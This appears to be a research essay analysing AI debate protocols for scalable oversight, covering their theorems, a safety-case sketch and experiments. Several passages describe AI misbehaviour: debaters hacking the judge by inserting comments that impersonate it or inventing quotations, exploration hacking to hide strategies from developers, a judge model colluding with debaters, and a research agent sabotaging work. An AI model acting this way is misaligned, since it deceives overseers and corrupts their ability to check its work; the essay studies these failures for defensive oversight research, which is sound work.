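The more robust a computation is, the lower the upper limit on its sensitivity, as the October protocol measures it. Li and colleagues show this by giving each of the ℓ answers in an ε-robust computation a weight of 1/(εℓ). Any set of changes that overturns the result contains more than εℓ answers, so its weights add up to more than 1, as the definition of sensitivity requires. The weights of all the answers add up to 1/ε, so a computation that is 1% robust has a sensitivity of at most 100.

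The reverse doesn't hold, because robustness gives every answer equal weight. Suppose a claim requires that a blood sample was labelled correctly and that most of 999 tests on it were positive, and suppose all 999 were positive. A wrong answer about the label is enough to overturn the claim, so the computation isn't even 0.1% robust, and a verifier that picks entries at random has to check nearly all of them to be sure of checking the label. But the sensitivity is only about 3, and Bob would pick the label a third of the time.

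The protocol also assumes that the true answers are robust, but it doesn't test this. If 49 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice can get a majority by adding one false answer, and random checks will probably miss it. In the sensitivity-based protocol, Bob would reject her count of 50 as too fragile.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the two frameworks as incomparable. Chen and colleagues' framework requires a complete description of the computation at the start, and Alice has to carry out all of it. In the October protocol, the parties agree in advance only on the rule for combining answers, and Alice breaks down only the claims that Bob picks. For a three-level tree with 99 subclaims per step, Alice has to answer all 970,299 claims at the bottom in Chen and colleagues' framework, but only about 87,000 subclaims over 293 debates in the October protocol.

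On the other hand, the July protocol accepts computations of any shape and requires only that the whole computation be robust, while the October protocol requires stability at every step. But the July protocol may need more human labour. If the true answers in that tree split 66 to 33 at every step, Alice needs 4,913 false answers to overturn the result, or about 0.5% of the total. The verifier must then ask about 900 questions for a 99% chance of catching her, compared with 293 in the October protocol.

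Chen and colleagues list one case as an open problem: the verifier has no description of the computation because nobody knows how to do the task. The October protocol partly addresses this, since Alice proposes the breakdown, but people still have to confirm that each breakdown would settle the claim.

### Letting the verifier play Bob

Chiesa and colleagues asked whether a verifier can check an AI system's conclusion without learning the confidential data behind it, such as an employee's medical records. They proved that a single prover can't allow this for every computation that consults an oracle. They extended the result to debate by showing how to remove the opponent.

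The verifier runs the honest Bob's strategy itself and sends Alice his replies, so she sees exactly what she would see in a debate against him. Completeness guarantees that she wins against any opponent if her claim is true, and soundness guarantees that the honest Bob beats any Alice if it is false, so both error rates carry over unchanged. The verifier's running time and its number of questions to the oracle each increase by Bob's.

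Doing without a second debater requires a single honest Bob who can beat every Alice, and a verifier with enough compute to run him. The four protocols differ on both points.

| Protocol | What the honest Bob does | If the verifier plays Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate (2018) | Finds the false subclaim with unlimited computing power | Infeasible |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Runs the whole program | The verifier repeats the whole computation |
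| Prover–estimator debate | Gives probabilities suited to the Alice he faces | The argument fails, because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Solves a linear program and draws a subclaim in each round | Cheap if each step has few subclaims or a simple rule |

A verifier that repeats the whole computation needs Alice only if she contributes something it couldn't have found itself, such as a research plan. Chiesa and colleagues count Bob in doubly-efficient debate as efficient because they let the verifier run for as long as the computation takes, or longer. Developers who want oversight to use little compute can't let the verifier run that long.

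### What the opponent still adds

In theory, the best case for keeping Bob is a fragile computation. Suppose Alice claims that none of a program's 1,000 functions leaks data, and Bob can predict what a person would say about each one. If one does leak data, Bob can read them all and name it, and a person checks only that function. With Alice alone, the verifier has to ask people about nearly all of them. Chiesa and colleagues point out that a second prover allows fast verification where a single prover doesn't, although it doesn't help with privacy.

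A verifier could run its own model to predict human answers, but that model would be doing Bob's job with more influence over the result. When Bob objects wrongly, a person looks at the disputed step and overrules him. If the verifier trusts its own predictor, the predictor's mistakes affect the verdict without that check.

The case for removing Bob is strongest when the computation is robust, because random checks are then enough. The verifier doesn't need an opponent as capable as Alice and willing to expose her. Random checks can also find mistakes that both debaters would miss if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot.

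If a fixed program replaced Bob in training, developers would not have to train two systems against each other, and Alice would just learn to maximise a score. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have already trained models to prove their answers correct to a verifier, but only for computations that ordinary interactive proofs cover.

A trained Bob, however, might recognise some false subclaims. If he did so half the time and otherwise drew at random, he would expose a false answer in about 25% of debates in the example with 66 favourable papers out of 99 at each of three levels. Random draws alone may do so in as few as 1.7%, in which case a trained Bob would give Alice useful feedback about fifteen times as often. Li and colleagues mention one large effort to train models in mathematical reasoning that used a similar idea, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising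 the criticism.

In the sensitivity-based protocol, developers could use both a trained Bob and a random draw, tossing a coin before each debate to decide which one picks the subclaims. An honest Alice with a stable argument would be no worse off, and a lying Alice would face at least half the chance of being caught that the random draw guarantees, however badly the trained Bob played.

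## What the theorems assume about judges, models and training

A debate ends with a person answering a question, whether a trained system or a random draw plays Bob, and the theorems assume that this answer is correct. They also assume that an honest Alice can answer her own subclaims. For developers to use the protocols, training must also produce debaters who play as the proofs describe.

### Judges who are consistently wrong

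Asking many people averages out the random errors in their answers. But if most of them misjudge some kind of question in the same way, even the full computation that a debate replaces gives the wrong result.

A debate can also go wrong where the full computation wouldn't. In the three-level tree where every claim rests on 66 favourable answers out of 99, overturning the conclusion takes at least 4,913 wrong answers, or 1.7% of the supporting answers at the bottom. If the judge is wrong about only 0.5% of them, a full check still gives the right conclusion.

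In the sensitivity-based protocol, however, each debate ends at one of these answers. If that answer is drawn at random, an honest Alice loses one debate in 200, so she has about a 77% chance of losing at least once over the 293 debates needed to catch a liar. If Bob has learned which answers the judge gets wrong, he can steer every debate to one of those answers and always win. Alice can protect herself only by predicting the judge's mistakes and repeating them, so training would teach her to say what the judge believes.

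*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar prediction about AI systems that do safety research. Training discourages the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a way for debate to tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate would consult a person on a marked question, Bob writes the answer himself.

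If Alice's false argument works only because the judge is mistaken about certain questions, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if any ε fraction of the answers are wrong. Bob can also change correct answers, so Alice loses even with a true claim if she has no such argument.

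The rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob. The copy decides whether to reject the human answer to each question, and the judge tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Irving acknowledges that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. He also leaves open whether the method works for debaters with limited computing power.

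A harder problem is deciding which questions ε is a fraction of. One option is the questions people normally answer. People plausibly get 99% of these right, but trained debaters might bring the judge very strange questions, all of which could fall into the remaining 1%. Another option is the questions that trained debaters actually bring to the judge. Developers can observe these, but they have less reason to trust people's answers to them.

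A reader pointed out that the first choice can also make Bob too powerful. With a million ordinary questions and ε at 1%, Bob may rewrite 10,000 answers. If a claim depends on fewer than 10,000 questions, he can rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice loses however good her evidence is. The objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the claim, as he does in Irving's version with the saved copy.

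A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without an independent source of right answers. Someone replied that developers can sometimes pay for more expertise and time to get more accurate answers, then compare those with ordinary judgements. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly, though the person replying conceded that this "isn't amazing". That would set ε by how much error the method can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

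A judge who answers every question correctly can still miss a trick that spans several of them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that Alice could define a term differently in two subclaims, and people who see only the claims at the bottom of the tree may never notice. Cross-examination catches this, but prover–estimator debate has no equivalent protection. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine the two.

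In most training debates, a model would stand in for the human judge, which adds another possible source of error. Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but they don't know whether the tests could give a reassuring result for very capable judge models.

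### Knowing an answer without having an argument

The revised protocols require an honest Alice to know much more than the answer to the main question. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to predict people's judgement at every step. In prover–estimator debate and the sensitivity-based protocol, the guarantee for an honest Alice assumes provability, so she has to know the right answer to every subclaim.

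An honest Alice can be wrong about only a small share of the claims at the bottom of the debate. In the sensitivity-based protocol with ρ = 4 and three rounds, a liar may lose as few as one debate in 64, or about 1.6%. If Alice is wrong about 3% of the bottom claims and they are drawn at random, she loses about 3% of her debates, and the judge can't tell her from the liar. With six rounds, the liar's minimum falls to one debate in 4,096, so Alice would have to be right about more than 99.97% of the bottom claims.

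The equilibrium theorem for prover–estimator debate has similarly strict conditions. Again with ρ = 4 and three rounds, it guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if provability and stability each fail on at most one question in 25,600.

A model might correctly guess which of two experiments will work 90% of the time because it has seen thousands of experiments, yet be unable to say how it recognises the promising ones. Asked to justify a choice, it could list ten reasons that sound sensible, but it would be right only 60% of the time about whether any given reason is true.

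In the sensitivity-based protocol, about four of the ten answers would be wrong, so Bob would often draw a false one even when the main claim was true. In prover–estimator debate, Alice would know that Bob's probability for the main claim was too low, but she would have little idea which reasons he had misjudged. Bob could keep her reward at zero, as he can when she has no stable argument. She would get the same score for a good hunch as for a bad one, so training would not teach her to report her hunches accurately.

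Buhl and colleagues raise this problem for AI research in particular, where people often choose between plans by taste. They also suspect that turning this kind of knowledge into step-by-step arguments could require very large trees, which would make training harder even if the arguments exist.

One reply is that soundness still holds, so Alice's hunches would be wasted but wouldn't help her win with false claims. This helps somewhat if developers mainly want to avoid rewarding lies. It helps less if they need the model's judgement about which safety experiments to run and a competitor is willing to trust that judgement without a debate.

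Alice could also argue from her record. If 900 of her last 1,000 guesses were right, people can check that, and the argument doesn't depend on any single guess. But the record supports a new guess only if the new experiment resembles the old ones, and a deceptive model could be accurate wherever it predicted that people would check.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau described a more practical hope, noting that current models already apply skills learned on questions with checkable answers to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next. He thought the value of debate depended on how much effort it would take to make this transfer more reliable. That may well happen, but none of the theorems covers this transfer. Barnes doubted that any protocol of this kind would capture everything a model knows. Even the protocol she hoped for, which would accept more long arguments,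 might leave out things for which models "have no human-understandable arguments".

### From a theorem to a trained system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, who worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. They had in mind prover–estimator debate, which was not yet public. The table lists the sketch's four main claims and the part of each that a theorem about debate could support.

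| Claim | What a debate theorem can supply | What developers must show in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game | Proof that such a pair of debaters exists, and that Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice | Training actually found such a pair, and neither debater held back |
| Near that equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | Proof that debate closely matches the full computation | The full computation is right, and small errors don't change its result |
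| The agent stays about as accurate once in use | Nothing | Continued training corrects any drift |
| At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Nothing | Serious harm would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with |

Bob's existence is a weak starting point for the first claim, because developers would still have to find him by training. Buhl and colleagues support the feasibility of this with a result that equilibria can be computed quickly in leader–follower games small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak because a large neural network could play in too many ways to list in a table.

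Training could also stop too early, at a point where no small change helps either debater but a larger one would. A more worrying possibility is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he wants to hide from people. His scores would level off and training would look finished, but Alice could then earn a high reward for false answers.

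Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, which they call "a major gap". They suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, Bob probably wasn't missing a strong reply. This works only if the extra training makes Bob try what he had been avoiding, and it seems less suited to finding a better strategy that Alice never tried. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, which gives a rough minimum for what a system that explored properly should achieve.

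They still prefer this problem to the usual one of detecting hidden intentions, because developers would need to show only that the model wasn't passing up reward. They wouldn't need to define scheming or look for it inside the model. But showing that the model isn't passing up reward is reassuring only if the reward is right, which depends on the judges.

The second claim also needs an argument that the full computation tolerates small errors, and Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for this blank. They expected instability to be harmless because the protocol would "simply return no answer" to unstable questions. The published protocol gives a weaker guarantee that holds only on average, so a developer looking at one answer may not be able to tell that the debate failed to settle the question.

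### Keeping the error rate low enough

The rest of the safety case depends on how the company uses the agent. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing research that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The developers use debate to evaluate its actions throughout, and they retrain it at regular intervals.

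Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the agent chose it to do as much damage as possible. Their sketch then requires that sabotage take at least Z bad actions and that the agent take fewer than Z in a run. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average, so Z has to be well above ten.

A low average error rate isn't enough by itself, because an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and took only bad actions in the next would also have an error rate of 0.1%. The sketch therefore relies on frequent retraining to keep the error rate low within each run, and on the resets to keep the runs from building on one another.

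The sketch also gives a formula for the total harm. Let c be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that debate training leaves behind. Compared with a system that always acts as intended, the total loss grows at most in proportion to

ck√T + cε′T.

The first term is the loss from reacting late. Its average per decision shrinks over time, but the second term's does not. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, and leaving out constant factors, the second term becomes larger after 100 million decisions. If a system is used for long enough, the loss therefore comes mainly from errors that debate never corrected.

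Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained to check papers debates it several times, and the developers accept it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a flaw 10% of the time, all five of five debates would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But the debates would share a model and probably a judge, and a blind spot common to all five would leave the chance that they all miss the flaw near 10%. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists the lack of a good way to combine correlated evidence as a reason existing debate protocols may not work.

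If one bad action could cause a disaster, the last two claims would fail. Retraining afterwards would be too late, and developers would need strong evidence that the system behaved the same way in use as in training. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in this position. They hope earlier systems, kept under tight restrictions, could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

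*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In industries where failures kill people, a safety case guides how hazards are handled throughout a system's life, but alignment safety cases have mostly been used to justify systems already built. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which fixes the setting before training begins and continues training during use. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their own argument "is not strong with current techniques".

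### Correct answers that still do harm

The safety case mostly counts wrong answers as errors. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving point out that many tasks have several acceptable answers, so a system could always answer correctly and still choose among those answers to serve its own aims. Holland and colleagues found the same freedom in debates that end in a correct verdict.

Pfau and Irving propose an additional game that would reward a system for varying its choices unpredictably. They say it is unclear how well the game would work for systems with limited computing power. A reader objected that the game might do no more than make harmful choices about as common as harmless ones.

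### Which assumptions are new

In 2018, Irving and colleagues already assumed an error-free judge and optimal play. They measured success by whether the right answer won, so their theory did not cover harm from a correct answer.

Theorists needed a separate assumption of provability only once they limited the debaters' computing power. The 2018 theorem did not need it because its debaters could work out the answer to any subclaim. The repairs also added conditions on the argument itself. Doubly-efficient debate requires a full written argument and, when people disagree, the Lipschitz condition. The two later protocols require stability.

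The assumption about training also changed. Prover–estimator debate relies on training to find a suitable Bob, while the proofs for the other two revised protocols specify what he has to do. Even with the sensitivity-based protocol, developers would have to train an honest Alice who knows the answers to her own subclaims.

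## Which of the revised protocols have been tested

Only one published experiment seems to have used any of the revised protocols. Guan and Hou trained small language models to play prover–estimator debate, but the models learned too little to show how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. Nobody seems to have published a test of doubly-efficient debate, and the sensitivity-based protocol appeared only in October 2026. The three experimental studies of debate that Li and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before prover–estimator debate existed.

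### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers. The prover and estimator both began as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two much stronger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration of training and the prover in every fifth, following the theory's recommendation to update the estimator more often.

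The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in runs of up to 100 iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 50%.

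Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies", but their measurements show that the prover barely learned anything. They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, though the first limitations they list are model size and computing power. Their experiment can't separate a structural problem from a lack of scale.

It also made the estimator's task easier. The stronger models labelled the subclaims as true or false, and the estimator learned directly from these labels. In the real protocol, a person judges only the last claim, because nobody knows the answers to the others. If an estimator can't learn even with this help, that is a bad sign for training models of this size. But Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used shallow trees and planted no hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation.

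### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In most earlier experiments, the debaters could read a story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that human judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between language models and 60% of the time without help.

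Training has produced smaller gains. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of hidden story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, puts its improvement in judge accuracy at about 4%. The baseline in such comparisons can also be weak. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said an AI judge in one earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

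A liar has little room for obfuscation in these debates because both debaters have the whole story. An honest debater can reread it and quote the sentence that refutes the lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges went wrong in human consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with the same text can point that evidence out, but having the same information is not enough to defeat an obfuscated argument.

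The gains also shrink when the judge can read everything the debaters can. Kenton and others (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, and found weak or no effects on those tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

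### Training against a judge that can be fooled

More recent experiments use problems with checkable answers and show the judge the whole solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The model solved a problem as Alice and wrote a short critique as Bob. A weaker Gemini model judged whether Alice's final answer was right.

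Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near the peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

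The steadiness matters more than the two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, he won almost every debate by being long-winded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by allowing it no hidden reasoning and fewer than fifty words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed them. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

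Bob's bluffs are the opposite of an obfuscated argument because he wins by claiming a flaw that doesn't exist. Under doubly-efficient debate, he would have to name one line for a person to check. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to weigh the whole exchange, much as the judges did in the earliest human debates.

A side experiment comes closer to Barnes's position in the debate about the two pipes. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and he learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy, and the experiment doesn't show that Bob was unable to find the errors.

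Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge without any training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. On a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

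An obfuscated argument would meet the first of these conditions and make the second useless, because Bob would have no specific objection for the judge to check. Elasky and colleagues state that their protocol differs from the theoretical protocols designed for such arguments.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works with Pfau, imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. It generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. On 28 questions in code, logic and formal proof, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques produced no measurable further improvement.

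This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that their Alice had many training steps to learn how to beat a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that it may not have pushed its own solutions hard enough for stronger critics to matter.

The group also noticed that critics that couldn't reason in private before writing often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one, by which time the judge distrusted them. A debater who isn't sure where a flaw lies needs a way to say so without losing credibility, and the estimator's probabilities would provide one. Arcadia Alignment has not yet tried protocols that break a problem into subclaims, though it plans to.

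### Critics that read whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model whose mathematical training Li and colleagues compare to debate. Its developers trained a verifier to find problems in proofs, then trained the proof writer to find and fix such problems in its own work before submitting it. Another check, called meta-verification, tested whether the problems the verifier reported were real. This largely stopped the verifier from inventing flaws, a habit that Kenton and colleagues' Bob picked up. The developers used more computing power to verify proofs that were harder to check, and used the results to improve the verifier without human labels.

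A hidden error in a long proof is a milder problem than an obfuscated argument. The proof is written out in full, so a verifier that reads every line will reach the faulty one, and the work grows roughly with the proof's length. Doubly-efficient debate covers this case. More reading doesn't help with the RSA-2048 argument, because nobody could write it out. The two problems overlap when a proof is too long for the verifier to check, and further verification then amounts to an exhaustive search.

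Other researchers plant errors in scientific work and ask models to find them. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that programs that write peer reviews missed faulty logic inserted into papers. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into machine-learning papers and tests whether models can identify and locate them. These benchmarks measure how well a critic finds a flaw that the experimenters already know about. Experimenters could study obfuscation the same way, by planting a flaw and telling neither debater where it is.

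### How reliable a debate has to be

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes asked for experiments with well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability", rather than whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

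A rough calculation supports her. Detecting a real improvement from 74% to 84% with good odds takes about 260 debates under each set of rules. If a protocol is supposed to be right more than 90% of the time, 29 correct verdicts in a row would make a true rate of 90% or less unlikely. At an hour per debate, that is 29 hours of judging instead of 520. The researchers would still need to check that judges can't answer the questions unaided, because otherwise the correct verdicts wouldn't show that debate helped.

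Irving agreed. He thought that the follow-up experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscation, which left too little experimental work on the details. The UK's AI Security Institute, where he then worked, hoped to run more debates with people and to build datasets that elicit obfuscated arguments. He had already told Pfau that Barnes's experiments had a higher standard of success than some later ones, and he asked Pfau and Barnes to discuss it.

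Pfau proposed debates about textbook proofs in which the debaters would see the proof and the judge wouldn't. The dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the debaters would argue about which proof is more natural. Such debates wouldn't test how debate handles hidden flaws, since the dishonest debater's case need not contain a false step.

The two standards also differ in that Barnes's measures whether the judge reaches the right verdict, while Arcadia Alignment's measures how accurate the proposer becomes. Alice can improve even while the judge makes many mistakes, as long as better answers still win more often. Accuracy on checkable problems is a reasonable place to start, but it is weak evidence about questions where a wrong answer has an argument that nobody can refute.

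In 2023, Anthropic planned an experiment that met part of Barnes's request. Judges would train extensively on questions with known answers, working with the same debaters throughout. They would evaluate one continuous conversation instead of a tree of subclaims, which avoids obfuscated trees but loses the savings in effort that trees were meant to provide. Anthropic expected this design to be less brittle, but also expected some questions to take extreme effort to settle.

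### An experiment with a bug that neither debater can find

Only the prover–estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues predicts that Alice should gain nothing from an argument with a flaw neither debater can locate, if Bob honestly spreads his doubt over her subclaims.

Experimenters could test this with 100-function programs that each contain one planted bug. They would tell both debaters that the program produces a wrong result, but not where the bug is. The debaters would be copies of one model. They couldn't run the code, and each could read only a few functions.

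Before the debates, the experimenters would ask each model to find the bug and keep only the programs where it did no better than chance. They would need a strict rule for what counts as finding it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in designs for machine-learning studies, counts a critique as exact only if it identifies what was altered, how it was altered and why the change is a mistake. It puts other plausible flaws in a separate category. The experimenters would need such a category too, because real programs contain bugs that nobody planted.

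Alice would claim that the program is correct, though she and Bob both know it has a bug. The experimenters would supply the breakdown into ten files of ten functions each, so that the test doesn't depend on whether the model can write sensible subclaims. Under the older rules, Bob picks a file and then a function. Under the new rules, he gives each file a probability of being clean, which is 90% if he has no idea where the bug is.

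Alice gains 0.1 if she calls that probability too low for a clean file and loses 0.9 if she does so for the faulty file, so she averages zero if she guesses. The table shows what the theory predicts for the first breakdown if both debaters play well.

| Who knows where the bug is | Older rules: Alice gets away with the lie | New rules: Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 99 times in 100 | 0 |
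| Both debaters | Never | 0 |
| Only Alice | 99 times in 100 | up to 0.9 |

The first row is the most important test because the two protocols differ most there. The last row shows that a flaw Alice planted herself would test something else, since she could gain by pointing to it in a file Bob had called clean. About 200 debates would be enough to detect whether Alice picks out the faulty file 20% of the time instead of 10%.

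The result isn't certain in advance, because real code contains cues, such as some functions looking messier than others. Bob has to account for these cues in his probabilities, or Alice will exploit them. Large numbers and their factors give neither debater such cues, so that version would mainly check that the experimenters had implemented the rules correctly.

The experimenters would also need correct programs, to test whether Alice is rewarded for honesty. She could support some of them with many overlapping tests and others only with a claim that each function has no bugs. Bob could pretend to doubt her. The theory guarantees her a reward only for the first group, and only if the tests make her case stable enough, so she should do clearly better on those programs than when she lies about a faulty one.

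None of this requires training, so it could come earlier than in Guan and Hou's plan, which leaves obfuscation until the models learn stably. To test training, the experimenters could freeze Bob and train Alice until she starts to gain from his mistakes, then freeze her and measure how much training he needs to bring her average back to zero. If he needs as much training after each of her updates as he did at the start, training the pair would take far more computation than the theorem's comparison of their sizes suggests.
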